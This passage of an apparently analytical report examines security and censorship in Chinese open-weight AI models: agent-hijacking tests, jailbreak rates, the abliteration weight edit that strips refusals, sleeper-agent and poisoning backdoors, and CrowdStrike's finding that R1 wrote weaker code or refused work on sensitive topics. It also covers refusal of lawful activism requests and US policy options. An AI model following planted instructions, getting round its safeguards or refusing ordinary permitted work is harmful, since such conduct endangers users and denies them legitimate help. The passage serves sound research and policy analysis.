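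The DHS order doesn't clearly separate these cases. Its data argument concerns models that DeepSeek hosts, but its removal clause also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish article that draws on The Register, says it is unclear whether this means products that call a DeepSeek model or any program written with one's help. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reads the clause as covering models on American servers and considers that excessive, since American hosting removes most of the data risk tied to servers in China.

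She is right about the data. The order's only other argument against the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and it cites research on flaws in the iPhone app as evidence. The app is separate software, so its flaws are not evidence about the weights. DHS could have made a better case with CAISI's tests of the models themselves.

### Planted instructions

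An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works, and it can mistake text in them for orders. Agent hijacking exploits this weakness. For example, an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, and the agent follows it when summarising the inbox. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer or to the model.

CAISI uses simulations to test whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in data. In early work, its staff used AgentDojo, a framework built at ETH Zurich. According to CAISI, it gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with a hidden malicious one, and the testers record whether the agent carries out the malicious one.

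In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested agents built on three DeepSeek models. The most secure model, R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

We can't tell from the ratio of 12 how often the models failed, but DeepSeek's R1-0528 can't have failed more than 100% of the time, so the American average can't have been above about 8%. The ratio also shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a planted email hijacks an American model 3% of the time and R1-0528 36% of the time, and that attempts are independent. After ten such emails, the chance that at least one has worked is 26% for the American model and 99% for R1-0528, so neither would be safe to trust with passwords.

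Any model is more vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for it. In CAISI's early tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that testers designed for the model succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Resistance to known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against a determined attacker.

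The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 dealt with this by using both kinds of attack. CAISI built a private test called HijackEval, in which an agent works with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers tried four malicious tasks through each of these three routes, for 12 combinations. For each model and combination, they used one set of scenarios to find the strongest of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set, because a real attacker would also test attacks in advance. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test.

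CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks against each model, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This is the more informative result, because a developer can train a model to recognise 31 public attacks without making it much harder to fool in other ways. However, the search covered only one malicious task and one route.

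GLM-5.2's performance shows that a Chinese developer can make an open-weight model that resists hijacking much better than R1-0528 did, and that vulnerability to hijacking isn't inherent in cheap models. CAISI used different tests and attacks in 2025 and 2026, so the results don't show how large the improvement was.

Running a model on a company's own server does not protect an agent from hijacking. The agent still reads email from strangers, which can contain malicious instructions, and if it has internet access it can send files to an attacker. Limiting what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each outgoing message, helps wherever the model is run.

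### Jailbreaks and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its training to refuse. Unlike hijacking, which harms the user, it helps a user who wants to do harm. CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, and R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95–100% of cases, compared with 5–12% for the American models.

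CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so these results better describe the model when third parties host it or users run it themselves than when it runs in DeepSeek's app. On its own service, DeepSeek adds a separate filter around the model. In its *Nature* paper, the company rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and claimed it was much safer with the filter on. CAISI's comparison group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss alongside GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4. If the 5–12% range covers gpt-oss, open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's result, and OpenAI trained its model to refuse more reliably.

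According to MeriTalk, CAISI warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". For example, the headline figure counts answers but doesn't measure how useful they would be to a criminal. The later GLM-5.2 assessment corrected this by also measuring how much relevant detail each answer contained.

For that assessment, testers wrote 30 requests about cyberattacks, each with a clearly criminal purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without a jailbreak. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, because some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant. GLM-5.2 did much better than R1-0528, though again on a different test.

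The testers then dropped the criminal framing and gave GLM-5.2 ten attack-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. It never refused. American companies' safeguards can stop such work partway, and CAISI ran the American models for this test with the filters the public gets. Z.ai's choice to allow this work isn't clearly wrong, since security teams do it to find out which flaws matter most, but it means an attacker needs no jailbreak if the request sounds professional.

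UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar result with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated company network, though it was much less capable at both than the best American models. The institutes published no hijacking or jailbreak results for K3.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A fluent but wrong answer would count against a model, so the result somewhat overstates the danger.

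All these comparisons favour the American models, because CAISI tested those closed models with their companies' outside filters on and the Chinese models as bare weights. Customers would get the models this way, so it is a fair comparison of products, but it can't show whether Chinese developers trained their models less carefully. An American host that put a good filter in front of GLM-5.2 might close part of the gap.

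### Why anyone can remove the safeguards

An open-weight model's refusals are learned behavior stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can change that behavior. One way is to retrain the model on a small set of examples in which it answers harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes a quicker method, known as abliteration, that needs no retraining.

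They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, at the same point in each. They averaged the states in each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result, r, is the direction in which the model's state moves when it is about to refuse. If r̂ is the same direction scaled to length one, the weights can be edited with

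W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

for every matrix W that writes to the internal state. The second term is the part of W's output that points along r̂, so the edited model can never move in the direction of refusal, and it otherwise behaves almost as before.

Arditi and colleagues tested the method on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, from Meta and Google in the United States and Alibaba and 01.AI in China. All of them largely stopped refusing, regardless of the developer's country.

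Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and tested what it could then do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The modified model remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models, including DeepSeek's. OpenAI took these results as a reason to publish the weights.

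It seems right to judge an open-weight model from any country by what it can do without its safeguards. CAISI says its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 give only a lower bound on misuse, since users who host the model can bypass the safeguards. A high refusal rate still stops casual misuse and keeps a customer-service bot from embarrassing its owner, but a capable criminal could get around it with perhaps an afternoon's work. The danger from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 therefore depends much more on their cyber skills, which trailed the American frontier by several months, than on how often they refuse.

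A Chinese developer can do much about misuse only when the model runs on its own service. There it can refuse requests, look for patterns across accounts and ban users, as Anthropic does. A third-party host can do the same if it wants to. Once someone has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the host can take them back, and a new version with better safeguards doesn't replace the old copies.

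### Whether DeepSeek's code gets worse on sensitive subjects

A model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure programs for everyone except users at a particular ministry. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer planted one on purpose. The nearest thing to evidence is a November 2025 report by the American security company CrowdStrike that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

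CrowdStrike downloaded the full R1 and ran it itself, so that filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and made 121 versions of each by adding different details about the customer, such as a region, a religious group or an industry. R1 answered each version five times, and an automated grader checked the roughly 30,000 answers for serious security flaws. Without any added detail, 19% of the programs had such a flaw. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

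The increase may be smaller than it looks. Each wording was tested on 50 tasks with five answers each, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 wordings, a few would score well above the average by luck. The mention of industrial control may also explain part of the increase. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported from CrowdStrike's tests that R1 produced flawed code for 22.8% of requests that involved industrial control systems and mentioned no region. If both figures come from the same set of tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, or 11 programs out of 250, which chance could easily explain.

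Other results are harder to dismiss. The Post reported that 42.1% of the programs had flaws when the control system was meant for Islamic State. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a complete plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the model's weights, not from a filter on the service.

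Islamic State is the most useful comparison because Beijing isn't the only government that objects to it. A model trained not to help bad people might write careless code for anyone its training associates with something bad, and Chinese rules on political content could put Tibet and Falun Gong in that category. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that this sort of side effect was more likely. Researchers had already shown that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere.

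An accidental weakness can still hurt a customer, but it calls for a different response from sabotage. It would probably vary from one model to the next, and the developer could train it away. CrowdStrike tested R1, so its figures may not apply to V4 or to other companies' models. The 19% baseline is the larger practical problem for most users, because it affects all their code. Checking programs for flaws before using them will catch many of both kinds.

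### How far inspection can rule out a backdoor

Planting a trigger is fairly easy. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training, including a stage in which testers searched for bad behaviour and trained against it, and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases the training taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

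Someone who posts enough pages on the web might be able to plant a simple backdoor in an American or a Chinese model without the developer's knowledge. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, though the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much text. Gibberish is much easier to plant than subtle flaws in code, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could do serious damage.

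Ordinary testing can't find a well-chosen backdoor trigger, because an attacker would pick one that typical prompts never contain. If an agency runs 100,000 typical prompts and sees nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 100,000 prompts of that kind set off a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing all of them at a million per second would take about 32 years.

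Inspectors can learn more about a model with open weights, because they can look inside it. Anthropic found in 2024 that a simple statistical test on the internal states of its sleeper agents, models it had deliberately backdoored, could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise and repeat the examples used to poison them. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when a backdoor inserts varied flaws into code. Both methods were tested on backdoors that researchers had planted, and an intelligence agency that knew of the methods could design a backdoor that is harder to detect.

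Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient test can find by querying the model, assuming standard encryption is secure. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Nobody has shown that this second result extends to large language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspection will find a backdoor.

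Inspection can find crude backdoors and lower the odds of others, but it can't prove that R1 or Kimi K3.1 Pro has none. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra and Claude, and outsiders can't examine their weights at all. Customers who trust those models are relying on the companies' incentives and on American courts. DeepSeek also has an incentive to avoid sabotage, since anyone can keep examining its published weights for years, and one proven backdoor would ruin its business abroad. That makes a deliberate backdoor unlikely, though a government planning for a war over Taiwan may reasonably refuse to rely on that incentive. For everyone else, the precautions that limit hijacking also limit the harm from a backdoor, because a model can do little damage if it can't send anything out and someone checks the code it writes.

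## How censorship is measured

China's government openly requires AI companies to restrict political content. Researchers measure the effect by asking models about sensitive subjects and grading the answers. The censorship rates they report for Chinese models range from almost zero to more than 80%, depending on the questions, the language and whether they tested the company's service or the model's weights.

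### What the rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must use lawful training data, and must screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia.

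The CAC also checks compliance after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a report that these audits focus on how reliably models give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC said that Baichuan had stopped training its model on data from questionable sources and that 360 had got better at blocking sensitive content in its service.

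### Filters and weights

A filter is separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters of five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 sensitive questions and asked each one five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic between the chatbots and their own browser, so they could read text that a service sent and then hid.

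One question was "Who is the leader of China?" Alibaba's Qwen model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the answer reached the browser, but the user saw only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. DeepSeek's site, which was running V3, also blocked its own answer in at least four of five attempts in each language. A downloaded copy of V3 has no such filter, so the answer would stay on the screen.

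The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Filters on questions were very consistent, but filters on answers were erratic because a model words its answer differently each time. Only 29 of the 349 cases of answer-blocking happened on all five attempts, so a tester who asks once will miss many of them. The filters worked the same way in tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so foreign users face them too.

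Training can also build censorship into the weights, which stays in downloaded copies. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister, it once called the change a normal rotation of officials and four times cited reports of an extramarital affair. DeepSeek sometimes refused to explain the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine under Mao. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, notes that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models distilled from it.

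### Refusals

The simplest measure is the share of questions a model refuses to answer. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from three sources: events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

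When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early model from Zhipu, 10%. The American models refused 0–2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the group from before the 2023 rules. Its low refusal rate fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, though its academic origins might also explain it.

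Pan and Xu chose subjects that Chinese censors were known to suppress, so DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is a poor estimate of how often it refuses ordinary questions about China. They wrote the questions in June 2023, so the set leaves out subjects that have become sensitive since.

A high refusal rate may also come from general caution. *R1dacted* (2025) therefore counts only "local" censorship, where R1 refuses and most other models answer. This method judges R1 against models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini, so a subject they all avoid doesn't count as censored.

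Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a better method in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and tested newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

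The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests only to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to help organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese social-media censorship, which suppresses collective action but tolerates a good deal of criticism. The models were less tolerant of criticism, refusing 42% of requests for anti-government statements that involved no organising.

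These percentages are high partly because the requests were for help with activism, so they don't show that Chinese models refuse most factual questions about China. Results can also depend heavily on which American models are used for comparison. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. That 18-point difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

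### Omissions and evasions

A model can also answer a question but leave out the important part. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls this soft censorship and calls a refusal hard censorship. It looks for both in models' descriptions of well-known political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations.

To detect an omission, a researcher has to decide what a complete answer should contain. Pan and Xu required only basic facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek failed to give such facts in about 22% of its answers, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described China's management of the internet without mentioning its censorship, and another called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist.

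Models also make things up when they know little about a subject, so an error like the one about Liu Xiaobo may not be censorship. The automatic grading agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than OpenAI's, but DeepSeek's excess is large enough to take seriously.

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often avoided helping without refusing outright, by giving heavily qualified answers or pointing to official channels. Such responses made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only explicit refusals would therefore make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret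 images. Its tests included pictures censored on the Chinese internet.

### Agreement with official narratives

CAISI measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line. It asks politically sensitive questions and calculates the average percentage of party talking points that the answers agree with. If a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, that answer scores 25%.

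In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't have caused the difference.

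Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions and talking points. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. But K2 Thinking scored only 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12% because CAISI changed the questions. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had no section on censorship.

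The results of a test for propaganda in chatbots depend on which claims its designers count as propaganda. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate*, an audit by the American company NewsGuard, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims promoted by Beijing. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. NewsGuard counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China as false, but the dispute is about sovereignty as well as facts, and someone who accepts Beijing's legal position would grade the statement differently.

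C-Eval and CMMLU, two widely used Chinese benchmarks, include questions on how to discuss China's political system correctly, according to the China Media Project (2025). An answer marked correct on these benchmarks could count as a party talking point in CAISI's test.

Another source of bias is that testers usually choose subjects they already know to be sensitive. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) instead turns Chinese-language news articles on eleven subjects into general questions, removing names, dates and places so that the wording doesn't suggest an answer. This can reveal a slant on subjects nobody thought to check, but it will miss censorship triggered by a name such as Xi Jinping.

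### Differences between languages

Most tests find more censorship when models are prompted in Chinese, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. CAISI found a large difference for K2 Thinking. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese, though language mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese.

Liu and colleagues compared requests about China with otherwise identical ones about a foreign country. Unexpectedly, the gap in refusal rates was larger in English (about 62 percentage points) than in Chinese (about 20). Counting evasive answers as refusals narrowed the difference between the two languages but did not remove it. Filters can also be stricter in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory in English but usually let the model answer them in Chinese.

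The usual pattern has at least two possible causes. Censors have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, so models have less Chinese text about some events to learn from. Developers also have more reason to train for compliance in the language that Chinese regulators and most of their users read. If a model answers a question fully in English but evades it in Chinese, it probably learned the facts, and the evasion is more likely to come from compliance training or a filter. Translation can distort the comparison, since a neutral phrase in English may sound hostile in Chinese. Pan and Xu limited this problem in their grading by translating the English answers into Chinese and checking a sample by hand.

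### Removing censorship by further training

Retraining can remove political refusals as well as safety ones. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. The company identified about 300 subjects censored in China, gathered about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 on factual answers to those prompts. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions fully and reasoned as well as the original. Microsoft released its own retrained R1 that April and reported similar results.

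*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model showed little censorship before compression, but compressing its weights to save memory brought back some refusals in line with the party's position. The retraining had probably suppressed these refusals without erasing them. This matters because many people who run models on their own machines use compressed versions.

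Arditi and colleagues tested a method of removing refusals by editing a model's weights. This method would probably help less with omissions and slanted answers, because a model that gives them isn't refusing. It also can't add facts that the training text left out. Getting accurate answers about Tiananmen requires supplying accurate text about it and then testing the model in every language its users speak.

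DeepSeek's newer models may need more of this work than its older ones. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cites tests by the website SpeechMap in which V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese. R1 did so for 30%, and R1-0528 relied more on stock political phrases.

### How much it matters

Censorship rarely affects ordinary business use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found 18 refusals (0.08%) among 23,736 answers that eight Chinese models gave to financial questions. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Some reports from companies outside China also caused refusals because they mentioned the Hong Kong protests. The results depended on whether testers reached a model directly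 or through an intermediary, which can hide the developer's filter.

The refusals can be hard to predict. DeepSeek wouldn't give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao. A company that builds a travel or search service on a Chinese model may not learn of such refusals until a customer encounters one.

The effect could be much greater for someone who relies on a model for news or history. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a subject often ask sensitive questions just to test the model. Someone who knows little is more likely to accept an incomplete answer. A polite evasion is also harder to recognize as censorship than a deleted web page, which leaves an error message. The studies graded answers, so they don't measure how much readers' beliefs change.

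*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency on models from ten Chinese companies, found that the slant can also extend beyond the best-known subjects, with subtler steering on topics such as religion and culture. It warns that Europeans may use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing it.

Defenders of Chinese models object that American ones have slants of their own, and there is evidence of this even on the subject of China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared American models' answers to the same questions in Simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Lantern's summary, answers in Simplified Chinese were less opinionated and closer to censored text. All seven models showed the bias on at least one of four measures. If the measures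 were independent, an unbiased model would appear biased on at least one by chance about 19% of the time, so finding this in all seven is strong evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is large.

The likely cause is training text. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in a public training dataset, but says there is no sign that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, American models also refused 22.9% of requests about activism in China but none of the otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy. The refusals may be meant to protect users from arrest, but they still leave Chinese activists with less help than Canadian ones.

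These effects are smaller than those in Chinese models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how 19 models handled 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. Ten of the models treated the claims much like other political subjects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests about the claims critical of China and 70% of requests about harmless political claims, which suggests that it is cautious about politics in general and does not specially protect Beijing.

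These tests measure how models treat Chinese politics but not whether American models repeat the US government's official narratives, so they can't show which country's models are more biased overall. Anthropic gives Claude 94% for political even-handedness, but on a test it designed. A fair comparison would need a list of American talking points compiled as carefully as CAISI's list of Chinese ones, and graders from neither country.

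## Proposals to restrict the models themselves

US restrictions on DeepSeek mostly apply to government staff and contractors. American officials have also discussed measures that would affect private companies, and in October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own strongest models. Neither government can recall a model file once people have downloaded it.

### Why published weights are hard to control

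BIS can control chips because they are scarce physical goods. A few companies make them, and a chip in one data centre can't also be in another. But once a model's weights are released, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 20 minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second, and whoever has it can pass it on, so a ban after release would mainly bind people who obey the law.

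US export controls apply to things that leave the United States, so they don't cover Chinese models coming in. BIS did not restrict published weights even for American models. Its abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that it didn't control open-weight models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

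Governments can switch off a closed model much more easily than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order came in an unpublished letter, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. No government could switch off Kimi K3 this way, because Moonshot has published its weights.

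Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For a Chinese model, American law can reach the companies that host it, the government agencies that buy it, the firms that do business with its developer, and the chips the developer needs for its next model. A rule on hosts would matter most for the largest models, since few customers can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves. It would hardly affect Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which fits on one graphics card. Chip controls can slow development of the next model but don't affect one already released.

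### The American options

| Option | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018), or a new law | In force for DeepSeek; two House committee chairmen want a wider ban |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | No known listing over distillation |
| Treasury sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977), among others | Bessent raised the possibility in July |
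| Compulsory disclosure by companies | Unclear | Under discussion |
| Official warnings | None needed | Several since April |

Procurement bans have the firmest legal basis, because a government can choose what it buys. But the Department of Homeland Security's order covers only DeepSeek. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would require the government to keep a list of AI models from China and other adversaries and would bar agencies from using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Congress doesn't seem to have passed it, since one of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, was still calling for such a ban in November.

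The Pentagon has a separate list, known as 1260H, of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The list restricts what the Pentagon buys but does little to stop sales to the companies on it. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the three companies' subsidiaries in Singapore.

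BIS normally refuses licences to companies on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, so an entry would make it harder for a developer to buy American goods. It would add little to the limits on the best chips, for which Chinese developers already need licences, and it wouldn't stop Americans from downloading the developer's weights. The effect can be limited. Z.ai, for example, has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since BIS listed it in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. As of mid-October 2026, the United States had listed no developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

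Treasury sanctions could do much more, because they can bar Americans from nearly all dealings with a company. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop large American hosts from signing the separate agreement its licence requires, so only smaller hosts could lawfully offer K3.1 Pro. Sanctions on Z.ai would have less effect on GLM-5.2, because its licence lets anyone host it without an agreement. It's unclear whether sanctions could prevent Americans from using free weights. The 1977 law doesn't let the president restrict the import of "information or informational materials", and courts haven't decided whether weights count.

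The Commerce Department could more directly stop American companies from hosting Chinese models by using its power to block transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The administration hasn't used this power against Chinese models. It has mostly issued warnings, and the State Department has led an effort to tell foreign governments about distillation.

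In November, Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to disclose it on their websites. The aim would be to discourage use of the models without a ban, which might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the idea had much support or would lead to a formal rule.

Such a rule would cost companies little to follow, but "use" would be hard to define. The coding company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor editor, on a version of Kimi. Depending on the definition, companies whose programmers use Cursor might have to report it. Customers also couldn't tell whether their data goes to China if a company disclosed only that it uses Alibaba's Qwen, because that depends on who hosts the model.

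### The House investigation

Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. They wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, but says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. DoorDash said it had authorised several families of Chinese models.

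The two chairmen made 12 recommendations in their November report. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists no general ban on private use among the proposals. The chairmen also objected to American data-labelling companies supplying training data to Chinese developers. Congress could restrict that supply without restricting any published model.

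The recommendations may make little progress soon. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. Chip controls have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a bipartisan push to include stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the board reinstated 11 days after he resigned, has strengthened that push.

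### Dependence, security and revenue

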